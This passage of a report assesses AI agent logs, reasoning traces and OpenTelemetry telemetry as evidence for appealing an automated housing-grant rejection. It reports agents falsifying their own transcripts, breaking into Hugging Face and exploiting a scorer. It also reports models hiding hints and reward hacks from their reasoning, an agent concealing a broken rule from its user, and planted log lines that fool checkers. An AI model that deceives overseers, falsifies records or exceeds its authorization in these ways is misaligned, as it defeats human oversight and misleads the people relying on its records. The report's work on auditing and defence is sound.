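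However, separate software did not keep the transcripts accurate. They still contained falsified tool calls, because the agents had influenced what the software received. Hash chains would have preserved these false entries. The archivists' controlled procedure would not have helped much either, unless it controlled what reached the recorder as well as when the recorder wrote. The readers' main advantage was that the transcripts also showed how the agents had prepared the falsifications. Someone who read only the final tool calls would have missed the falsifications.

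The third capture point was at Hugging Face, whose own systems logged what the agents did there.

| Who writes the entry | Who could make it false | Example from the grant case | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, or software whose files the agent can edit | The agent, then or later | "I checked the income with the state agency" | That somebody or something put this text in the log |
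| Separate software that the vendor runs | The vendor, or the agent if it can affect what the software receives | The tool call for the income lookup, with the reply | What reached that software |
| The outside service | The service, or an intruder in its systems | The state agency's log of queries | Which request arrived, and which reply the agency sent |

The recorders in the second row vary widely in how much the agent can influence them. A recorder that runs on the same machine as the agent may be little better than a file the agent can edit. If it sits on the connection between the vendor and the state agency, on a machine where the agent can't run commands, the agent has far fewer ways to influence it. A housing office should therefore ask the vendor where the recorder runs and what the agent can do there. A US court's test for business records would probably not reveal this difference,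 because a falsified entry can look as timely and routine as a true one.

### Hugging Face's log as a check

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reconstructed the attacker's actions by running language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. It published the disclosure on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, so the reconstruction did not depend on OpenAI's account.

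Hugging Face could establish what had happened on its servers but not who was behind it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that the disclosure described the attacker only as some autonomous agent framework, and that OpenAI supplied the name. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned through Hugging Face that it was responsible, when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. An identifier shared between the two companies' logs would have connected them much sooner. In the grant case, the vendor could send the run identifier with each income query, and the state agency could store it.

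The two sets of records agree on at least one important fact. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents losing access at that time. Neither company wrote the other's log, so this agreement is strong evidence of when the access ended.

On other points the records are less independent than they look. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines, so their report can't confirm them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also contributed to the longer report that Hugging Face released in late July. That probably made the later report more accurate, but the disclosure of 16 July is more useful to a reader who wants a more independent account.

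In the grant case, if the vendor's trace and the state agency's log both show that the agency returned 38,000, the person hearing the appeal can be fairly sure that it did. If the vendor's trace agrees only with the log of a gateway that the vendor also runs, she has learned much less. The July agents got deep into Hugging Face's servers, and an intruder with that kind of access may be able to change even an outside service's logs.

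### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

A model's written reasoning is "faithful" if it reports what actually influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions what they changed. They use this indirect test because there is no second log of the reasoning to compare with the written one.

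Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Others implied misconduct, such as a message that gave the answer and said it came from unauthorised access to a system. The researchers then looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and so had very probably used the hint.

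Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer. The researchers also tried to improve faithfulness by training a model on harder problems that required more reasoning. Faithfulness improved at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent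 on another.

These models are old now, and a model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing that it did. Later work suggests that models reveal more when the task is harder. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier tests with versions of the hidden task hard enough that the models needed to write out intermediate steps. The models then revealed what they were doing. The July agents' behavior is consistent with this, since they were planning long, complicated operations and their reasoning was full of admissions.

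A grant decision is closer to the multiple-choice test, because a model can compare an income with a limit, or be influenced by an old note about a missed payment, without writing anything down. If the note influenced the rejection, the agent could easily produce a tidy explanation about income that never mentions the note.

Anthropic's researchers still treated written reasoning cautiously in 2026. To judge whether a model sabotaged a task on purpose, they weighed its reasoning together with what it appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. For the housing office, the similar runs would be forks of the original run with the note removed.

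### A training run that removed the admissions

How often a model mentions its shortcuts also depends on how its developer trained it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning.

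According to the main results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the training run, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

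If the signs of cheating are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. An auditor who searched only the reasoning for suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest.

The figures from these two studies help show how strongly a model's silence about an influence counts as evidence against that influence. Suppose the person hearing the appeal starts out thinking there is an even chance that the old note influenced the rejection, then reads the reasoning and finds no mention of the note. If the model leaves out a share s of real influences and never reports one that wasn't there, the chance that the note influenced the rejection is now s / (1 + s).

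| Share of influences left out (s) | Where the figure comes from | Chance that the note mattered, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | Google's run, at the start | 10% |
| 36.4% | Google's run, at the end | 27% |
| 61% | DeepSeek R1, hint test | 38% |
| 75% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hint test | 43% |

The silence has moved the estimate only from 50 to 43 per cent in the last row, but much further in the first. None of these numbers comes from a test on grant applications. The person hearing the appeal would not know which is nearest to the vendor's model, and the vendor would know only if the provider had tested the model and disclosed how it was trained. Some models may also be better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, and that nobody knew this at release because the test for it did not exist yet.

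### A summary adds a second filter

The outside investigators and the developers who ran these tests had the raw reasoning. A housing office would usually have a summary at best. Google seems to have done the same as OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a developer complains that summaries had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning and that the original was available only as an encrypted "thought signature". According to Google Cloud's documentation, some requests fail unless the developer's program includes these signatures, so a vendor may have to send reasoning it can't read.

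Providers have reasons to withhold raw reasoning, which could help a competitor train its own model. OpenAI limited the extracts in the July report to protect its intellectual property. But a summary is weaker evidence, because information can be lost at two points. The model may leave an influence out of its reasoning, and the summary may omit something the reasoning contained.

The July investigation includes an example of the second loss. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review it, that agent suggested the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators could correct this because they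 had the transcript, which a housing office with only a summary would not have.

A log should label a summary as a summary, and name the model that wrote it if the vendor knows. The office shouldn't quote it as the agent's own words. The vendor could also keep the encrypted original in case a court later orders the provider to decrypt it, though it can't count on the provider still having the key.

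### Why the reasoning is still worth keeping

Despite these problems, the July investigators would have understood much less without the reasoning. Hugging Face's log showed an intruder downloading private datasets, which looks like theft, but the agents' reasoning pointed to a different main purpose. Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. For about 60 per cent, it found that understanding the scorer was the main reason. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but the pattern fits what the agents did and what they told each other.

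The remedy depends on why the agents acted. If they attack a company to steal answers, better protection for the answers might be enough. If they attack it because their tasks are impossible and they expect a strict scorer, the developer also needs to fix the test.

The agents' reasoning also contained evidence that they were not simply confused about their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Log entries for its actions could not have established that it knew this. The investigators had some grounds for taking such passages seriously, because the agents had shown no interest in altering their reasoning, even while they tried to alter their transcripts, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning.

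*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected reply from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent identified an explicit rule and recognized that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user in its message. Anyone who had kept only the message would have had no reason to investigate.

Human explanations have similar faults. In an experiment much like Anthropic's hint test, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

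Courts require officials to give reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who ends someone's welfare payments after a hearing must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. Other people can then test those reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court compared this explanation with the internal record, concluded that it seemed contrived, and sent the decision back. A false reason can therefore be useful evidence if other records survive to check it against.

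The comparison supports keeping an agent's reasoning, but that reasoning can't replace the office's own, because a model can't be held accountable for a reason as an official can. The rejection letter should therefore give reasons that the caseworker has checked and the office is prepared to defend, such as the applicant's income of 58,000 and the limit that applied that day. The office should keep the model's text in the file as a working paper.

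Keeping the reasoning also has drawbacks. It may repeat private details from the application or contain speculation about the household, so the office should protect it and delete it on the same schedule as the saved contexts. If developers begin to penalise models for reasoning that looks bad in an appeal, they may also get the result seen in Google's training run. An office or regulator that wants useful reasoning should not ask for embarrassing passages to be kept out of it.

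### What someone can cite it for

How much weight the agent's reasoning deserves depends on the fact in dispute. Suppose it is available in the grant case, and the applicant suspects that the old note led to the rejection.

| What someone wants to prove | How good the reasoning is as evidence | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the income | Poor | The tool call and the state agency's log |
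| The agent had the note before it | Good, if the reasoning quotes the note accurately | The saved context |
| The note influenced the rejection | Moderate, if the reasoning relies on the note | Many forked runs, with and without the note |
| The note did not influence the rejection | Weak, if the reasoning merely leaves it out | The same forked runs |
| The agent identified a rule and broke it | Good for the first part, if the reasoning discusses the rule | The rule in the context, and the action in the log |
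| The income justified the rejection | Irrelevant | The figure and the income rule |

Statements in a log deserve more weight when they hurt the party offering it than when they help. A vendor has little to gain from inventing reasoning that relies on the note. If the vendor instead produces an explanation that cites only income, the applicant can fairly ask for the forked runs before anyone treats that explanation as true.

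## Current agent telemetry tested against the criteria

People who build monitoring tools can argue that a good trace is already the record an appeal needs. The vendor's software writes each span automatically at the time of the call, whatever the agent decides to do, so nobody composes the account later with a dispute in mind. ISO 15489 and the American hearsay exception for business records use much the same criteria for a reliable record. The trace is also detailed, with 52 timed entries and a root span, while a caseworker who rejected the application by hand might leave two or three notes. It costs little because engineers need it anyway to keep the service working. By default it leaves out the text of the application, so a household's private details don't end up in a debugging tool.

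Traces are also getting easier to obtain. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers send traces from its Claude models and agents to the monitoring tools they already use. If a vendor can choose where its traces go, the housing office could ask it to send a copy to a system the office controls.

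The main weakness of this argument is that the default, which protects privacy, leaves the text containing the disputed income figure out of the trace.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions require

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of an agent's spans and their fields. They define separate kinds of span for invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. In the grant case, the root span could be an "invoke_agent" span and the income lookup an "execute_tool" span. Each field has a requirement level, which indicates whether tracing software should fill it in.

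| Requirement level | When the software fills in the field | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | Name of the operation; name of the model provider |
| Conditionally required | When a stated condition holds, often that the value is available | Agent's name and version; conversation identifier; model requested; type of error |
| Recommended | Normally | Model that answered; temperature; number of tokens read and written |
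| Opt-in | Only if someone switches it on | Standing instructions; messages to and from the model; tool definitions |

These examples come from the agent and model-call spans in the conventions OpenTelemetry had published by April 2026. The arguments and result of a tool call are also opt-in, so a vendor can follow the conventions in full and still have a trace with no income figure. The trace can also omit the agent's version if the vendor never assigned one.

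OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out messages and tool definitions by default because messages are likely to contain personal data and tool definitions can be large. Tracing software may also let its users filter or shorten messages, so a vendor that turns on message recording could still lose the end of a long tax reply.

No field in these conventions records who authorised an action or which rule the agent applied. The vendor can add its own fields for both, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

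The conventions are also unfinished. The April text had the status "Development", which warns users that it may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026), a post by a Taiwanese security blogger, still described them as unstable on 8 October.

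Changes to the names matter more for old traces than for new ones. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider. It also replaced the separate event for each message with three fields for instructions, input and output, because those events were hard to search. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tracing software not to switch users to the new names by default, so old and new names are in use at the same time. Fngi warns that a dashboard filtering on one name can silently miss data stored under another. An auditor looking for every rejection that used a particular provider's model would have the same problem.

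Before agents can produce these spans, someone has to find the right places in each framework (the software that developers build agents with) and map its operations to the shared naming conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it. Engineers review the agents' plan and the resulting code. The review deserves care because a mistake in the tracing code affects every trace the framework later produces.

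### What happens to a trace before anyone reads it

Traces often pass through a program called a collector on their way to storage. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's telemetry as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store. *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), from the tracing service Honeycomb, shows customers how to use the collector to standardise field names and redact sensitive content before the data reaches Honeycomb.

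All this is sensible for monitoring, but someone who reads the stored trace later may be unable to tell what the collector removed or whether it changed a field. To follow the archivists' rule that every change should leave a visible mark, the vendor would have to keep each version of the collector's settings and the dates it was in use.

Many services also sample, which means keeping only some traces. OpenTelemetry's own software keeps every trace by default, but a busy vendor has good reason to sample. If it keeps one trace in ten at random, the applicant's trace has a 90% chance of being discarded. Keeping every trace that contains an error would not help, because nothing in the grant run failed. The lookup returned a figure, the case system accepted the rejection and the letter went out. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that can matter for sampling decisions: the operation, the provider,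 the model requested, and the server's address and port. A vendor that samples on these alone can't prioritize runs that rejected somebody.

By default, some products capture more content than the conventions do. In 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, traced runs automatically and included the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls unless the developer turned this off. It sent the traces to OpenAI, and customers with zero-retention arrangements couldn't use the tracing. LangSmith, a tracing service from the company LangChain, also captured inputs and outputs by default. It kept traces for 14 days, or for 400 days at a higher price. Honeycomb usually kept data for 60 days. Only the 400-day period would have covered an appeal after eight months.

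Who can edit or delete a stored trace depends on the service and on the permissions the vendor gives its staff. The housing office would have to ask about both, and about whether it can export the trace before the retention period ends. An export in OpenTelemetry's format is easier to move to another tool than one in the service's own format, but it will still lack anything the collector removed.

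### Scores against the criteria

The table scores two versions of the vendor's trace, one with the conventions' default settings and one with all opt-in content switched on. In both versions, the vendor stores the trace with a service that deletes it after some weeks. Each score is good, partial or poor.

| Criterion | Default | Content on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Partial | Partial | The trace identifies the operation, the provider and usually the agent. It has no standard field for the household or for the office that answers for the decision. |
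| Completeness | Poor | Partial | The default leaves out contexts, tool arguments and results. Switching content on adds them, but not the approval. |
| Controlled creation | Partial | Partial | Software writes each span at the time of the call. Nobody has decided what the trace of a rejection must contain, and sampling may drop it. |
| Accuracy | Poor | Partial | Without the income figure, nobody can check the trace against the state agency's log. |
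| Integrity | Poor | Poor | The conventions provide no hash chain or signature, and the collector can change fields. |
| Links to related records | Partial | Partial | Identifiers join the spans of one run. No standard field joins them to the approval, the rule or the case file. |
| Retention | Poor | Poor | The conventions set no period, and the service deletes the trace before the appeal. |
| Usability | Partial | Partial | An engineer can search and export the trace. A caseworker would need help to read it, and field names change. |

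Turning on content recording improves only two of the eight scores, but the improvement matters because those two cover the fact in dispute. A builder could fairly argue for a "good" on controlled creation, since the agent doesn't control when the software writes a span. The score is lower because the archivists also want someone to have specified the contents in advance, so that a reader can notice if something is missing.

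Even a trace that records content can be wrong about which company provided the model. Many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the tracing software may be unable to identify the company behind the address. OpenTelemetry therefore warns that the provider's name, one of only two required fields, may differ from the actual provider. Someone who needs to know whose model rejected the application should check the provider's name against the model's name and the server's address, if the trace has them.

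### The appeal with only the default trace

Suppose someone happened to export the default trace in the first week, and it is all that the person hearing the appeal has.

| Question in the appeal | What the default trace shows | What stays unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It ran the lookup tool at 14:02 and the letter tool at 14:10, without errors | What it looked up, what status it gave the case and what the letter contained |
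| What information did it have? | The 38th context was about 79,000 tokens long | The income figure, its date and everything else in the context |
| Why did it reject the application? | Nothing | Whether the income or the old note made the difference |
| Who authorised the rejection? | Nothing | Who clicked, what was on the screen and whether this was the first attempt |
| Has anyone changed the file? | Nothing | Whether the trace is as the software wrote it |

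The trace is enough to answer only part of the first question and none of the others. It doesn't show that the agent rejected anything, because "rejected" was an argument to the tool that updates the case, and recording arguments is opt-in. It also doesn't show which household the run concerned, unless the vendor happened to use the application number as the conversation identifier.

The trace would still be useful for finding better records. The state agency could use the time of the lookup to find the query in its own log and supply the figure. The office's case system may hold the approval, and the applicant has the letter. If all three records survive, the person hearing the appeal can reconstruct much of the decision, although she still won't know whether the agent read the figure correctly.

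If content recording were switched on, a reader could use the trace to answer the second question and nearly all of the first. They could also use it to rerun the agent without the note and try to answer the third. The trace would still not show who authorised the rejection.

### Approvals that no field can supply

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. They examined three collections of agent runs that researchers had published to test security and safety, so the finding does not cover the telemetry of working products. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 paper by two Google engineers, repeats the finding.

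Researchers tested whether a program could check recorded agent runs against rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". They used MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against rules about their order. In AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, none of the 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval. In STAC, a set of attacks made up of harmless-looking steps, 6 of 483 did. In R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, 2 of 571 did. None of the three datasets had real timestamps.

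With no approvals in the traces, the rules could only pick out risky types of action. They flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs, because honest users send emails and move money too. Similarly, if a housing office applied "no rejection without prior approval" to a trace without approvals, every rejection would look like a violation.

The gap exists because the user in AgentDojo writes one message and the agent then works alone until it finishes, so nobody has a chance to approve a proposed action. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of customer-service runs in which agents must get the user's confirmation before changing a booking or an order. In τ-bench, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change. The permission appeared in the text of the conversation because none of the 26 tools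 was an approval tool.

OpenTelemetry spans all have a start and an end time, so the finding about timestamps does not apply to them. The finding about approvals still applies. The conventions have no standard field for an approval, and if the caseworker clicks "approve" in the office's case system, the vendor's tracing software may never receive it. Adding a field to the trace would not fix that unless the case system also sent the approval to the tracing software.

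Kekatos and colleagues also show that text planted in a log can cause errors in the program that checks it. One of their rules flagged payments to anyone who had not appeared earlier in the account data. It flagged 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, compared with 44 per cent for a cruder rule that flagged all payments. But when the researchers planted a single line that looked like an account entry, 94 per cent of the payments that the rule had flagged passed as safe. They fixed this by trusting a value only if it arrived in reply to a lookup the agent had made, which stopped the planted lines from working without reducing detection.

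A grant applicant could try the same trick by including a line in the application that looks like a reply from the tax database. A checker that searched the trace for any income figure in the right format would accept that line as a real reply. OpenTelemetry's message format can give a tool request and its response the same identifier, so a better checker could require a matching request and response. However, recording these messages is opt-in, so the default trace doesn't include them.

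Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far to trust the source. They argue that these are easy to record because the program around the model has them all at the time of the call. The housing office's program may not, because the approval may be in one company's system and the tool call in another's.

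### What the code of agent projects suggests

Evidence about agent software in real use is more indirect. Nian and colleagues used a scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical by the scanner. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept text from the model without checking it.

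The scanner that produced the 617 findings looked for security weaknesses in code and did not examine any logs, so the findings don't show how well the projects keep records. Nian and colleagues argue that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit, which is plausible but untested. A tool that runs whatever text it receives could also let an agent reach its own log, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. But a project could have many such weaknesses and still keep an excellent log on another machine. Nian's group also used its own scanner, and several of the six projects are research code rather than products someone would buy to process grants.

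Their review of published work is more direct evidence. They checked 11 earlier approaches to evaluating, monitoring or auditing AI systems against five requirements: recoverable actions, coverage of the whole run, checkable rules, responsibility, and integrity. None met all five. Integrity and coverage of the whole run were the most neglected, and both are also weak points of the default trace.

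### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a complete log doesn't make the cause of a failure obvious. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures. They defined the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

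The experts found this hard. They spent about 84 hours on it in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers. Language models did worse. Zhang and colleagues tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for naming the exact step.

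Newer scores are much higher than the 14.2 per cent that the November paper cites as evidence that current traces support this work poorly. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from, then follow the error back through the map. Their best results on the same 184 failures were 72.3 per cent for the agent and 52.7 per cent for the exact step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3 and 50.0 per cent for a method that first narrows the log down to likely steps.

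Better models account for a good part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues reran the three original methods with 2026 models, the best of them found the exact step in 37.5 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough because the tests were not identical. But the logs had not changed, so much of the original difficulty lay in reading them rather than in what they left out.

Deng and colleagues give an example that resembles the dispute about the income figure. An agent retrieved a table of the highest-earning films. A second agent left out one film when it compared this table with another, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The log contains the retrieved table, so anyone can see that the table was correct and the second agent was responsible. A default OpenTelemetry trace would show a retrieval followed by two model calls, and nobody could tell from it whether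 the table was wrong or the second agent had misread it.

Finding the error is usually easier in an appeal than in these tests, because the applicant has already pointed to the income figure. The scores matter more when an office audits its rejections without a complaint. If its software identifies the wrong step nearly half the time, a person has to check each answer before anyone relies on it.

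### Recording what passes between the parts of an agent

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that ordinary traces are organised around the wrong events. They record model calls and tool calls, while many failures happen when the surrounding program moves information from one place to another. The paper identifies eight such transfers. In the grant case, they would be these:

- The tax reply enters the agent's context.
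- The program loads the income rule and any saved notes.
- It shortens the context by summarising earlier steps.
- It saves a note about the applicant for later runs.
- It merges that note with older ones.
- The agent acts, for example by sending the letter.
- The program returns to an earlier state after an error.
- The agent hands part of the work to another agent.

A transfer can let in unchecked text, lose something in a rewrite, or only partly restore an earlier state. A partial restore can happen when a model's server keeps working data from a step that the program has cancelled, so the cancelled text may still affect the next answer. The paper cites tests in which this changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases. The cancelled text was no longer in the request, so even a perfect copy of every request would not include the text that caused the change.

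The proposed remedy is a short record at each transfer, linked by hash to the previous record. It holds the time, who or what acted, the approval that covered the action and how many times the agent has already used that approval. It also identifies the inputs and outputs by hash, labels how far to trust each one, and lists any checks and their results. The count matters because an agent that retries or restarts after a crash can act on one approval several times. Without the count, a single click in the grant case might appear to authorise a second letter with different wording.

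The engineers tested a working version on 240 constructed runs, half of them with a deliberate fault.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without checks by a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

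The gap is large, but the test favours the proposal because the engineers inserted six kinds of fault that they had designed the records to catch, such as a lost instruction or a reused approval. Real failures will include some that nobody planned for, and the paper acknowledges that testing on live systems is still needed. Removing fields from the records was more informative. Without the links between what went into each transfer and what came out, the share of faulty steps found fell from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. This supports the archivists' insistence on the bond between records.

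The design also assumes that nobody who runs the system will rewrite the store. In the grant case that means trusting the vendor, so the housing office would still need an outside copy of the hashes.

### Why telemetry makes a poor substitute for a record

Builders of monitoring tools can fairly reply to these low scores that telemetry was meant to help engineers keep a service working, not to serve as a record. A sample of traces is enough to find a slow database, keeping traces for a few weeks gives engineers time to fix most faults, and leaving out personal data is good practice. If every trace had to meet the archivists' criteria, monitoring would cost more and engineers would have access to thousands of households' private details for years.

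This reply is right about telemetry, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a good trace is already the record. Nian and colleagues take much the same position. They regard monitoring tools as useful infrastructure, but point out that a dashboard with prompts and tool names can still lack approvals, the requester's identity and protection against changes.

The practical answer is a separate record-keeping layer that takes what it needs from the run and files it with the case. In the grant case it could work as follows:

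1. A gateway between the agent and its tools saves each request and reply in full, including the income figure.
2. When the agent tries to reject the application, the gateway holds the request until a caseworker decides.
3. The office's case system stores the exact text and figures she saw, and gives her approval an identifier that the gateway attaches to the request.
4. Once the rejection takes effect, the layer copies the minimum record into the case file, together with the identifier of the trace.
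5. The case file follows the office's retention schedule, and the vendor can delete the trace whenever its engineers no longer need it.

The delay would be small. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway they built that allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes signed, hash-chained entries. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and more than 14.7 milliseconds for one call in twenty. At the median, the grant run's 12 tool calls would take about a tenth of a second longer, not counting the caseworker's reading time. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks that its developers chose for the test, and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. It records which program made a call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it, so the office would still have to record its own decision to let the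 agent prepare rejections.

The records also take little storage. The transfer records in the November paper averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 200 transfers would need about 105 kilobytes, plus the text that the records point to. Existing tracing software can carry these records as spans, so a vendor need not build everything from scratch. The paper suggests starting with actions and approvals, which is probably the right order for a housing office because the default trace has no approval.

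The organisational work is harder. Someone at the office has to decide what the file of a rejection must contain, and two companies have to agree on identifiers. The office will also have two accounts of the same run, the case file and the trace, which may disagree. It should name the case file as the official copy in advance, and check the state agency's log if the two differ.

A buyer can't yet settle all this by citing a standard. The obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging by AI systems, was a draft in 2025, open to votes by national standards bodies, and European bodies were working on a version to support the AI Act's logging rules. The draft covers what AI systems should be able to log and how to structure the information about each event. A general standard may help the office ask for a capable logging system, but it can't specify that the record of a rejected repair grant needs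 the income figure, its date and the caseworker's approval.
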